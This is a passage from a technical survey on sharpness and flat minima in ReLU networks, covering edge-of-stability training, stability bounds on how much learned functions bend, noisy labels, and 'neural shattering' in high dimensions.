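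Derivatives of a whole training run have the same limitation. Li, Zhou and Yan (2026), in *Branch Geometry and Finite-Radius Sensitivity of Hard-ReLU Training*, trained a one-weight model from two starting points about 0.003 apart. The ReLU switched on at step 72 from the first start and at step 73 from the second. The derivative of the final loss with respect to the starting point predicted a lower loss from the first start, but the second gave the lower loss. The prediction was wrong because the derivative holds the switching step fixed.

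### Where the minima of the hinge loss lie

With the hinge loss, a common loss function, the Hessian is uninformative at every local minimum. For a label y of 1 or −1 and network output f, the loss is max(0, 1 − yf), which is zero when f has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*, proved that every local minimum of a ReLU network with this loss lies either in a cell where the loss is constant, possibly at its edge, or at a kink.

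Their proof uses the linearity in each layer. The hinge loss is also piecewise linear, so they add a wall wherever 1 − yf = 0 for some example. Inside a cell, the loss is then a constant plus terms that are linear in each layer's weights when the other layers are held fixed. Its second derivative with respect to any single weight is zero, so these second derivatives sum to zero and the loss is harmonic. A harmonic function's value at a point equals its average over any small sphere centred there, so the point cannot be a local minimum unless the function is constant nearby.

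The one-neuron network with x = 1 and y = 1 shows the possible cases. Its hinge loss is max(0, 1 − a max(0, w)). Where w is positive and aw is less than 1, the loss is 1 − aw, and a small change in the weights can always reduce it. Where w is positive and aw is greater than 1, the loss is constant at zero. Where w is negative, the loss is constant at 1, so these points are also local minima, although the network has learned nothing.

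Laurent and von Brecht call minima "flat" if they lie in a constant cell or on its edge and "sharp" if they lie at a kink that borders no such cell. The Hessian is zero inside a constant cell and doesn't exist at a sharp minimum. They proved that the loss at a sharp minimum is always above zero, so if the network can fit the data perfectly, no sharp minimum is a global minimum. For fully connected networks with leaky ReLU, they also proved that every flat minimum has zero loss, provided the data avoid certain exact coincidences, which have probability zero if the data are drawn from a continuous distribution.

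Ordinary ReLU networks can have flat minima with positive loss, as the one-neuron example shows. For networks with one hidden layer and two linearly separable classes, Laurent and von Brecht proved that such minima occur only when some training examples activate none of the neurons that contribute to the output. This does not hold for three or more classes.

The theorem concerns training loss. All minima with zero hinge loss are flat in its sense, regardless of how the networks perform on new data, so its flat–sharp distinction cannot explain why some networks that fit the training data generalise better than others.

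It also doesn't carry over to the squared loss, which is curved as a function of the output. With that loss, the one-neuron network has minima inside the cell where w is positive, and the Hessian there exists and isn't zero. Such minima are common. Karhadkar and colleagues proved that, with one input variable, almost all cells contain zero-loss minima if the network has enough hidden neurons with positive outgoing weights and enough with negative ones. The required number grows roughly as n log n for n training points.

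Even so, a minimum of a curved loss can lie exactly on a wall. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) gives the example of fitting the output a·max(0, w) to a target of 0 with weight decay. The minimum is at a = w = 0, where the penalised loss has a well-defined Hessian but the network's output has no second derivative. Results that assume twice-differentiable outputs therefore need a separate check that no neuron is at its kink on a training point.

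### Penalising the gradient norm in ReLU and GELU networks

Dauphin and colleagues found that the missing second derivatives can affect training as well as measurement. They added a gradient penalty to the loss, so that training minimised

L(θ) + ρ‖∇L(θ)‖

When the gradient is large, a small step can raise the loss quickly, so the penalty should push training towards flatter areas. The penalty's gradient is ρH∇L/‖∇L‖, so each update depends explicitly on the Hessian.

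They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, each with ReLU and with GELU, and averaged the results over five runs. On ImageNet, both versions reached 76.8% test accuracy without the penalty. As ρ increased, the GELU networks' accuracy rose until ρ reached 0.1, while the ReLU networks' accuracy fell over a similar range.

Their explanation is that the second part of the Hessian depends on the second derivative of the activation function. For ReLU this derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, and standard software also sets it to zero at the kink. The penalty therefore does not reflect what would happen if a neuron switched on or off. GELU bends gradually, so its second derivative is substantial even some way from zero, which is a sign that the neuron's response is about to change.

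The function zΦ(βz) is GELU at β = 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows. Its second derivative always integrates to 1, but is large only within about 1/β of zero, where its height is proportional to β. When β is large, few neurons have pre-activations close enough to zero to contribute to the Hessian, but those few contribute a great deal, so the Hessian becomes an unreliable guide to the surrounding loss landscape. With a penalty of ρ = 0.1, accuracy fell as β increased, but without the penalty β had no effect on it.

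In a more direct test, the experimenters changed the second derivative that the software used but left the outputs and first derivatives as they were. They replaced ReLU's second derivative with a bell-shaped curve around zero and set GELU's to zero.

| Activation function | Second derivative used in training | ImageNet accuracy with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | zero | falls as ρ increases |
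| ReLU, modified | bell-shaped curve around zero | nearly matches GELU |
| GELU | its true value | rises until ρ = 0.1 |
| GELU, modified | zero | poor, similar to ReLU |

This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the modified networks compute the same functions and have the same ordinary gradients as the originals. Oddly, it also implies that the update that harmed training was the correct gradient of the penalty at almost every point, since the second derivative of ReLU is zero inside a cell. However, both architectures use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input by its spread over the batch, so their outputs are not exactly linear in each layer's weights even when no neuron switches.

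Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which updates the weights using the gradient a distance ρ uphill, worked with both activation functions. For very small ρ it is equivalent to the gradient penalty, but for larger ρ the two methods gave clearly different results in ReLU networks. Dauphin and colleagues attribute this to SAM's finite step. The difference between the gradients at two points includes every jump at a wall between them. In the example with f = 10 max(0, w), the gradient is 0 at w = −0.01 and 10 at w = 0.1, although the Hessian at the first point implies no change.

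### The case for measuring sharpness over a finite radius

Finite-radius sharpness can detect walls in the same way. In that example, the largest rise in loss within a distance of 0.01 is zero, within 0.05 it is 0.08, and within 0.11 it is 0.5. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) studies two-layer ReLU networks, where the kink rules out a standard Hessian test of stability. It therefore uses finite perturbations, adding Gaussian noise to the weights 20 times and recording the change in loss.

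This may help explain why Cheng and colleagues found that, in many settings, finite-radius sharpness accounted for differences in generalisation much better than curvature at a point. They didn't test whether kinks were the reason, and smooth networks also have higher-order terms that the Hessian misses. The advantage also appeared in a vision transformer, which normally uses the smooth activation GELU, so kinks are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Itin's experiments separate the effect of crossings from that of smooth curvature, but don't relate either to generalisation.

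Sampling the loss at a finite distance does not guarantee better training either. Dauphin and colleagues added random noise to the weights, which penalises the average rise in loss around the current point, and found little gain in accuracy. When they instead penalised the trace of the Gauss-Newton matrix, estimated at the current weights, ImageNet accuracy improved by 1.6%.

Rescaling changes the distance to a wall, so a finite-radius measure still has to account for it. Adaptive sharpness does this by limiting the relative change in each weight, but that limit also affects which walls are within reach. A neuron with no bias, one input of 1 and a weight of −0.01 switches on only if that weight changes by more than 100%. A neuron with no bias, two inputs of 1 and weights of 1 and −1.01 has the same pre-activation, −0.01, but switches on if the first weight grows by just over 1%.

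## Proof: with one input, flat solutions have few strong kinks

Although rescaling can make any ReLU network sharp, it cannot make every network flat. In the one-neuron example, the data fixed the product aw, and the sharpness was at least 2aw for every choice of a and w. A similar lower limit holds for networks with one input and one hidden layer, and it is higher when the function bends more strongly within the range of the training data. The step size of gradient descent sets an upper limit on sharpness, so it also limits this bending.

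### Why the step size limits sharpness

Along a direction of curvature λ, the gradient at a small displacement x from a minimum is about λx. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore multiplies x by about 1 − ηλ. For positive λ, the displacement shrinks only if λ is below 2/η.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a curvature of 20, for which the critical step size is 0.1. With a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8. Starting from 1, x goes to −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51, and after 20 steps it is about 0.01. With a step size of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, so x goes from 1 to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, and after 20 steps it is about 38. The example also has a second direction, with a curvature of 1. Gradient descent converges along it at either step size, but the weights still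 diverge at the larger one, because one direction with curvature above the limit is enough.

The ceiling also applies to SGD if each batch is a random draw from the training set. The average position of the weights near a minimum then follows the same rule as in gradient descent, so a sharpness above 2/η drives them away. A sharpness of at most 2/η is enough to keep the weights close under gradient descent, but it may not be enough under SGD, because the noise can also push them away. A minimum whose sharpness is at most 2/η is called a stable minimum.

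### Sharpness tends to rise to the limit

The ceiling matters in practice because, as Cohen and colleagues found, the sharpness usually doesn't stay far below it. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step, and measured the sharpness throughout. In one run, a fully connected network learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, so the ceiling was 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and the weights then began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The loss kept falling over the long run, with brief rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the ceiling. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

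In another run, the experimenters cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began rising again until it reached the new ceiling, which is good evidence that the step size had been limiting it. With extremely small steps, the sharpness of a convolutional network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The rise was smaller in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, sharpness typically fell at the end of training. Cohen and colleagues did not claim that any of this affects generalisation.

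Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training survives at the edge. Let x be the displacement along the direction of greatest curvature, and let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. Each step then changes them approximately as follows:

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. While x is small, y grows steadily. Once y is positive, the oscillation in x grows too. A large oscillation makes the third-order term of the loss significant, and this term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The sharpness starts to fall when x² exceeds 2α/β. When y becomes negative, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again. Apart from these oscillations, training behaves like gradient descent constrained to the region where sharpness is at most 2/η.

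This analysis begins near the edge and takes the tendency to sharpen as given. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, gives a reason why training should reach the edge from any starting point. If a step has length ‖d‖ and the average curvature along it is r, it lowers the loss by ½‖d‖²(2/η − r). Adding up all the steps gives

Σ ‖d‖²(2/η − r) = 2 × (total fall in loss)

The right-hand side is at most twice the initial loss. If training runs long enough for the sum of squared step lengths to become large, r must therefore come close to 2/η at some steps. The proof assumes that the loss is twice differentiable, but a ReLU network's loss isn't where a neuron switches between active and inactive on a training point. The proof also gives no useful bound on r when the sum of squared step lengths is small.

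Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged out the oscillations and derived a differential equation for the smoothed path of the weights. The equation predicted long training runs accurately for several architectures, but became less accurate as they changed the activation function from GELU to ReLU. They consider the initial rise in sharpness unexplained. *Edge Flow* (2026) describes a continuous-time model that also reproduces the loss spikes and the oscillations in sharpness. In SGD the largest eigenvalue does not level off at 2/η, but large steps and small batches keep it lower. Some researchers therefore track "batch sharpness", which *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes as a directional curvature averaged over batches.

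### Kinks as spikes in the second derivative

To see what a ceiling on sharpness means for the function, consider a one-input network

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ)

As in the three-neuron example in the background section, the slope changes by a|w| at each kink. This also holds if w is negative, when the neuron's slope goes from aw on the left of its kink to 0 on the right. The second derivative of f is therefore zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it has infinitely narrow spikes. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, write it as

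f″(x) = Σ aᵢ|wᵢ| δ(x − τᵢ)

where τᵢ = −bᵢ/wᵢ is the position of the kink and δ is a spike of area 1. The "height" of a spike here means its area, which is the jump in slope. For the three-neuron function, the total bending, ∫|f″(x)|dx, is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

Unlike the sharpness, the spikes depend only on the function, so rescaling doesn't affect them.

### Low sharpness limits the total bending

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, connected the two. They studied networks with one input and one hidden layer, trained on half the mean squared error. Suppose that the network fits n distinct training points exactly and that none of its kinks lies on a training point. Then every set of weights that gives the function f has

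sharpness ≥ 1 + 2 ∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx

where g is a weight that depends only on the training inputs. The integral is a sum over the kinks, with the size of each jump in slope multiplied by the value of g at that kink. Since a stable minimum has a sharpness of at most 2/η, it follows that

∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2

A larger step size leaves room for less bending. The result holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights.

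The weight g(x) is the smaller of two quantities, one for the training points to the right of x and one for those to the left. If X is a training input picked at random, the right-hand quantity is

g⁺(x) = P(X > x)² · E[X − x | X > x] · √(1 + E[X | X > x]²)

The factors of g⁺(x) are the square of the fraction of points to the right of x, the average distance of those points from x, and a term that depends on their mean position. The quantity g⁻(x) has the same form but uses the points to the left of x. Near the right-hand end of the data, g⁺(x) is small because few points lie to the right of x and they are close to it. From the last point onward, g(x) is zero.

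For example, if the training inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and only one kink lies within their range, the theorem limits that kink as follows.

| Position of the kink | g | Largest jump in slope, η = 0.1 | Largest jump in slope, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 32.9 | 5.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.045 | 212 | 33.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.009 | 1,062 | 168 |
| 2 or more | 0 | no limit | no limit |

The proof starts from the Hessian at an exact fit, where only the Gauss-Newton part remains. This matrix is the average of ∇f(xⱼ)∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ over the training points, and its largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average gradient. The output constant c contributes 1 to that squared length. Now take a neuron with weights a and w and a kink at τ. Let p be the share of training points for which it is on, and let m be the mean of those points. The average derivatives of f are, up to sign, apm with respect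 to w, ap with respect to b, and p|w||m − τ| with respect to a. Together they contribute

a²p²(1 + m²) + w²p²(m − τ)²

The first term grows with the outgoing weight and the second with the incoming one, so rescaling can lower one only by raising the other. A sum of two squares is at least twice the product of their roots, so the contribution is at least

2|aw| · p² · |m − τ| · √(1 + m²)

This is twice the height of the spike multiplied by g⁺(τ) or g⁻(τ), depending on which side the neuron is on. The smaller of the two gives a bound that holds for both. The step from the squares to the product uses the same inequality as a² + w² ≥ 2aw for a single neuron. This inequality is why the theorem holds despite the rescaling problem. Rescaling the weights can make the solution for a smooth function arbitrarily sharp, but no choice of weights gives a flat solution for a strongly bent function.

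A kink near the edge of the data can add little sharpness, because its neuron can be on for only a few training points, and changing its weights then hardly affects the training loss. If the kink lies beyond the last training point, the neuron can be off for the whole training set, in which case the kink adds no sharpness.

Mulayoff and colleagues tested the theorem by fitting ten random points with 80 neurons, using step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.5 and the same initial weights in every run. As the step size increased, the functions became smoother, particularly near the middle of the data. With a large step size, the function was flat there but still bent strongly outside the data. The sharpness of the final minima matched 2/η, and at large step sizes the lower bound was close to this value. In another experiment, they tripled the step size when the loss first fell below 0.1. The loss jumped,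 and training ended at a smoother function than in an otherwise identical run without the change, so the larger step size must have caused the difference.

The effect did not appear at every step size. With moderate initial weights, all step sizes below a threshold led to the same minimum, because it was flat enough to be stable at all of them. Increasing the step size changed the function only when it made that minimum unstable.

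The assumption that no kink lies on a training point is also awkward, because very smooth functions that fit the data exactly tend to have their kinks there. Mulayoff and colleagues prove a second version for this case, using a slightly stronger notion of stability. This version adds a term to the right-hand side that grows with the ratio of surplus neurons (those beyond what is needed to represent the function) to training points, so the bound can be much weaker for very wide networks.

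### Total bending and the number of regions

The theorem bounds the weighted sum of the jumps in slope but doesn't limit the number of linear regions. If a kink with a jump of 1 is split into a thousand kinks with jumps of 0.001, all very close to the same place, the weighted sum barely changes but the function gains 999 regions. The theorem does limit the number of strong kinks in the interior. In the five-point example, g is at least 0.288 between −0.5 and 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the jumps in that interval can add up to at most 5.2, so no more than five of them can be 1 or larger. Decision regions are different from linear regions, and Li, Xu and colleagues have a separate theorem about them for large step sizes.

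Bending also differs from steepness, since a steep straight line has no kinks. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, show that flat minima limit the steepness of the function too. Their argument relies on the first layer, where the weights multiply the inputs. If this layer computes Wx and s is the gradient of the output with respect to Wx, then the gradient with respect to W has length ‖s‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to x has length at most ‖W‖‖s‖. Therefore

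‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖∇_W f‖ / ‖x‖

When the network fits the data exactly under squared loss, low sharpness keeps ∇_W f small at every training point, so the function can be steep there only if W is large or x is close to zero. This argument works for any number of inputs. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a version of the bound on bending for many inputs, but that version gives much weaker guarantees about generalisation, as the next section explains.

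### Noisy labels

A limit on bending is useful for generalisation mainly when the labels contain noise, because a function has to bend a lot to follow noise. But a network that fits noisy labels exactly has already overfitted them, so a theorem that assumes an exact fit doesn't cover the solutions one would want. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, removed this assumption. Without an exact fit, the second part of the Hessian, which multiplies the errors by the second derivatives of the output, no longer vanishes. They showed that it adds only a modest term to the bound:

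∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + R√(2L)

Here R is the largest size of an input (or 1, if that is larger) and √(2L) is the root-mean-square training error.

They also proved that gradient descent cannot converge to an exact fit of noisy labels unless the step size is tiny. If n equally spaced inputs have labels that are pure noise with standard deviation σ, neighbouring inputs are a distance of order 1/n apart and their labels differ by about σ. A function through all the points therefore has slopes of order σn. These slopes must change by a similar amount at about n places, so the total bending is of order σn². The sharpness is then also at least of order σn², so for a fixed noise level the step size would have to shrink as 1/n².

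The title's claim that stable minima "cannot overfit" applies to inputs in an interval strictly inside the data's range, where g stays above some positive constant. On this interval, the generalisation gap of every stable solution shrinks to zero at a rate of about n^(−2/5) as the number of training points, n, grows. For uniformly distributed inputs, the interval can be the middle two-thirds of the range. The proof assumes that the outputs and labels are bounded, and it doesn't depend on the number of neurons. It works because a fairly small set of functions can approximate all those with limited bending, and the training and test losses are probably close for every function in that set. A small gap doesn't guarantee a small error, since even a constant function has a small gap.

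A second theorem bounds the error itself when the labels are a true function plus Gaussian noise. Inside the same kind of interval, the mean squared distance between the network and the true function shrinks as n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors, so ten times as much data reduces it about 6.3-fold. No method can do substantially better in the worst case over functions with limited total bending. Kernel methods, whose predictions are linear in the labels, have a slower worst-case rate.

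This theorem needs stronger assumptions. The true function must bend no more than the step size allows, the network's weights must be bounded, and no kink may lie on a training point. The network must also fit the noisy labels in the interval at least as well as the true function does. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds such a solution, but in their simulations it usually did so after a small number of steps.

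In these simulations, a network with 100 neurons was trained on 30 points from a tent-shaped function with slopes of 2 and −2, with a noise level of 0.5. With a step size of 0.4 it learned a simple function with few kinks, while with 0.01 it fitted the noise. The error was lowest at an intermediate step size, because very large steps make the function too smooth to match the tent. No kink fell exactly on a training point. At large step sizes, most kinks lay outside the range of the data, one of them below −800, so they created no linear regions inside it. Large steps therefore reduced the number of regions in this experiment, although the theorem limits only the function's total bending.

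These results depend on the squared loss. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, prove that the corresponding claim fails for the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), which is common in classification. For equally spaced inputs with any labels, they construct a network that outputs γ for every positive example and −γ for every negative one, with a sharpness of at most a constant times

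(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

With 100 points, this expression is about 4.5 for γ = 10 and 0.0004 for γ = 20. The network fits every noisy label and becomes flatter as its predictions become more confident, because the logistic loss has almost no curvature far from zero. This construction shows that arbitrarily flat minima can overfit, adding to the earlier result by Dinh and colleagues that sharp minima can generalise well. Qiao and Wang recover a near-optimal error rate only between the leftmost and rightmost regions where the predictions remain uncertain, and only if they also assume that the solution already generalises to some extent.

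### Does SGD prefer flat minima below the ceiling?

The stability rule excludes minima sharper than 2/η, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining minima training will choose. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved this problem exactly for a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no activation function. The labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and sharpness is the trace of the Hessian. They rely on earlier results that SGD with a small step size approximately minimises

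L(θ) + (η/4) · E‖∇L_B(θ)‖²

where L_B is the loss on a random batch B. Among weights with the same training loss, the second term favours those whose batch gradients fluctuate least. Such weights need not be the flattest.

In this model, SGD reaches the same sharpness from any initial weights. If the noise is equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between outputs, that sharpness is the lowest possible. Otherwise it is higher, with no upper limit. With two layers, two uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, and two outputs that should each copy one input, the flattest solution has a sharpness of 8. The formula of Xu and colleagues gives the following values for SGD.

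| Noise variance in the two outputs | Sharpness SGD selects | Lowest possible sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 and 1 | 18.7 | 8 |
| 10,000 and 1 | 145.7 | 8 |

The noise in an output reaches the first layer's gradient through the second layer's weights. SGD therefore shrinks the second-layer weights for the noisier output and enlarges the matching first-layer weights, which unbalances the two layers. Full-batch gradient descent does not have this effect, and switching to it during training stopped sharpness from drifting upwards. In experiments with two-layer ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers, SGD also ended at sharper solutions when label noise was more uneven.

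The solution is consistent with the stability rule because it applies in the limit of very small steps, where the ceiling on sharpness is extremely high. It also implies that the sharpness of a network trained by SGD can reflect the noise in its labels. In the example, every minimum computes the same linear function, so the minimum with sharpness 145.7 makes the same predictions as the one with sharpness 8.

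## Proof: with many inputs, flat solutions can still fit noise

With one input, the function at a stable minimum (one whose sharpness is at most 2/η) cannot bend much inside the range of the data, so it cannot follow noisy labels there. A similar limit holds with many inputs, but it is very weak near the edge of the data. In high dimensions most of the data can lie near the edge, so a flat minimum can still fit noise.

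### The limit on bending

With many inputs, the activation boundary of a neuron with incoming weights w and bias b is a hyperplane. It is perpendicular to the unit vector u = w/‖w‖ and lies at a signed distance t = −b/‖w‖ from the origin. At the boundary, the slope in the direction u changes by a‖w‖, where a is the outgoing weight. Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and squared loss. They proved that if a stable minimum fits the training data exactly and no boundary passes through a training point, then

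Σ |aᵢ| ‖wᵢ‖ g(uᵢ, tᵢ) ≤ 1/η − 1/2

The weight g is nearly the same as in the one-input theorem, but computed from the training points after projecting them onto u. It is large when the boundary passes through the middle of the data and zero when it misses the data.

In one experiment, Nacson and colleagues trained a network of 40 neurons to fit 100 random points with 20 inputs. The sharpness of the final minima matched 2/η, where η is the step size, and the functions were smoother with larger step sizes. In another, a network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 512 images, and its accuracy on new images rose with the step size. However, Nacson and colleagues did not prove anything about generalisation.

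### A function that needs a second hidden layer

Given enough neurons, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Nacson and colleagues proved that this is no longer true if the network must also be a stable minimum. Their counterexample is a pyramid,

p(x) = max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|),

with at least two inputs and with training points that surround its base. As shallow networks approximate p more and more closely, the weighted sum in the stability bound grows without limit. For any fixed step size, stable shallow networks therefore cannot come arbitrarily close to p.

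A shallow network has difficulty representing the pyramid because each neuron's kink runs along an entire hyperplane, while the pyramid's kinks stop at its base. The network can approximate the pyramid only by adding more neurons whose kinks nearly cancel the unwanted parts.

A second hidden layer solves the problem. The first layer computes each |xᵢ| as max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ), and a single neuron in the second layer subtracts their sum from 1 and replaces negative results with 0. This takes only 2d + 1 neurons, and gradient descent converged to this solution with a suitable fixed step size.

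Stable shallow networks can still approximate very smooth functions. Nacson and colleagues proved this for an odd number of inputs d, under a condition on all the function's partial derivatives up to order d + 1. The condition becomes more demanding as d grows, and with 99 inputs it involves derivatives up to order 100.

### How much data flat solutions need

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) derives generalisation guarantees from the limit on bending. As with one input, dropping the assumption of an exact fit adds a term that grows with the training error. The paper calls the weighted sum on the left-hand side the weighted variation norm. For a general function, this norm is the smallest weighted sum among all ways of building the function from an affine function and ReLU neurons, possibly infinitely many.

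Their main results assume that the inputs are spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1. A boundary at distance t from the centre cuts off a cap of height h = 1 − |t|. For small h, the cap contains a share of the ball proportional to h^((d+1)/2), and its points lie at an average distance proportional to h from the boundary. The main factors of g are the square of this share and this distance, so near the edge

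g ∝ h^(d+2)

Halving the cap's height divides g by 8 with one input and by 4,096 with ten, so the limit on bending weakens much faster towards the edge when there are many inputs.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues bound the generalisation gap by dividing the ball into a thin outer shell of thickness ε and an inner ball. If ε is small, the shell contains few data points, so it can add only a little to the gap. For every boundary that crosses the inner ball, g is at least about ε^(d+2). This limits Σ|a|‖w‖ for those neurons, and known results then bound the gap there. A thinner shell adds less to the gap but loosens the bound for the inner ball. If labels and outputs are bounded, the best choice of ε gives a bound on the gap that shrinks as n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors.

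The gap therefore goes to zero as the number of training points n grows, but the guarantee is extremely weak in high dimensions. Liang, Qiao and colleagues also proved that with d > 1 inputs, the worst-case gap shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), whatever method one uses to estimate the test error from the training data. A better analysis therefore could not remove this problem.

The proof of this lower bound uses caps near the surface of the ball. About h^(−(d−1)/2) caps of height h fit without overlapping. Each cap has its own neuron, which is active only there and produces a bump of height 1 or −1. This requires |a|‖w‖ = 1/h, but since g is about h^(d+2), each neuron adds only about h^(d+1) to the weighted sum. Together they add about h^((d+3)/2), which is tiny for small h, so the limit on bending permits every combination of positive and negative bumps. When h is about n^(−2/(d+1)),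 each cap contains about one training point, and one noisy label is not enough to determine the bump's sign reliably. The caps cover a share of about h of the ball, so the mean squared error is also of this order.

Weight decay avoids this weakness because it penalises a neuron at the edge as much as one in the middle. Its penalty for each neuron is a² + ‖w‖², whose minimum under rescaling is 2|a|‖w‖. Weight decay therefore limits the same sum over neurons as stability does, but with g replaced by 1. For low-norm solutions, earlier work by Bach and by Parhi and Nowak gives a gap of about n^(−1/4) for any number of inputs. The table shows how much more data each rate requires to halve the error, ignoring constants and logarithms.

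| Inputs | Flat solutions, lower bound | Flat solutions, upper bound | Low-norm solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 times | 256 times | 16 times |
| 9 | 32 times | about 1 million times | 16 times |
| 99 | 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times | 2²⁰⁰ times | 16 times |

For flat solutions, the true worst case lies between the two bounds. The lower bound shrinks more slowly than the low-norm rate only with more than seven inputs, so the theorems do not establish a disadvantage for flat solutions with seven or fewer.

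The edge of the data's range matters even with one input. Qiao and colleagues proved that the squared error shrinks as n^(−4/5) strictly inside that range. Over the whole range, Liang, Qiao and colleagues prove only n^(−4/11), and they show that no method can do better than n^(−1/2) in the worst case for functions with this kind of limited bending.

### Neural shattering

Liang, Qiao and colleagues use the term "neural shattering" for solutions in which each neuron is active on very few training points but has large weights. The activation boundaries cut the data into small pieces, and the network can fit each piece separately.

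The mechanism is simplest when all the training inputs have length 1, so that they lie on a sphere. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, proved that a flat network can then fit any labels at all. It needs at most one neuron per training point:

1. A hyperplane just inside the sphere cuts off a small cap around one training point xᵢ and leaves all the other points on the other side.
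2. A neuron with this boundary is active only on xᵢ. With an outgoing weight of 1 or −1 and an activation of |yᵢ|, it produces the label yᵢ exactly.
3. Small changes to this neuron's weights affect the output at xᵢ and at no other training point. The squared length of the gradient there is yᵢ² + 2, and averaging over n points reduces its contribution to the curvature to (yᵢ² + 2)/n.
4. Different neurons fit different points, so their contributions occupy separate blocks of the Hessian. The largest eigenvalue is the largest contribution, not the sum.

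The constant added to the network's output increases the sharpness by at most 1. If no label is larger than D in size, the total is therefore at most

1 + (D² + 2)/n

With 1,000 points and labels of size up to 3, the sharpness is at most 1.011 even if the labels are pure noise, so the solution is stable at any step size up to about 1.97. But with one input, the sharpness needed to fit noise at equally spaced points grows as n², because only the two outermost points can each have a neuron that is active at no other point.

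This formula does not include the size of the incoming weights. If other training points lie close to xᵢ, the cap must be small, and ‖w‖ must be large for the neuron to reach |yᵢ| there. A cap of height 0.01 and a label of 1 require ‖w‖ = 100, but the sharpness stays the same. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) uses similar neurons for inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, and finds that weight norm separates memorising from generalising networks but flatness does not.

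When the points lie inside a ball, neurons can isolate those near the surface in the same way. The outermost tenth of the radius contains 10% of the ball's volume with one input, 65% with ten and over 99.99% with a hundred.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds such solutions. They generated 512 training points in a ten-dimensional ball, with a linear target function and label noise of variance 1, and trained networks with 2,048 hidden neurons. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, the sharpness stayed near the ceiling of 2.2. Each neuron ended up active on at most about 10% of the data, and the mean squared error was about 1.105. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.1, all neurons remained active and the error was about 0.055.

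The paper calls these figures training errors, but they make sense only as errors against the noise-free target. A network that reproduces the noisy labels exactly has an error of about 1, the variance of the noise, against the true function. The large-step network had therefore fitted the noise almost completely, even though it was flat. The weight-decay result is less impressive than it looks, because the target varies so little over a ten-dimensional ball that a network that always outputs zero would have an error of about 0.083.

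This comparison changed the step size and the weight decay together, so it doesn't separate their effects. Another experiment, with five inputs, varied only the step size, apart from adjusting the number of training epochs to keep the product of the two constant. Larger steps left more neurons active on only a small part of the data, and the weights of the neurons that remained active grew. This experiment is better evidence that large steps cause shattering.

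Liang, Qiao and colleagues also measured how quickly the error fell as the training set grew from 32 to 512 points. With five inputs, a step size of 0.2 and no weight decay, it fell roughly as n^(−0.1), so halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. With weight decay and a smaller step size, it fell faster than n^(−0.5), so four times as much data was enough to halve it. The target was linear in all these experiments, and the comparison could differ for functions that need many kinks.

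### The shape of the data

Real images have thousands of input values, and networks learn from far fewer examples than these rates would require. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the shape of the data. They use half-space depth, the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through a given point. If a boundary crosses a region of depth 0.2, at least 20% of the data lie on each side of it, so g cannot be very small there. Stability therefore constrains the network in deep regions, so shattering can occur only in shallow ones.

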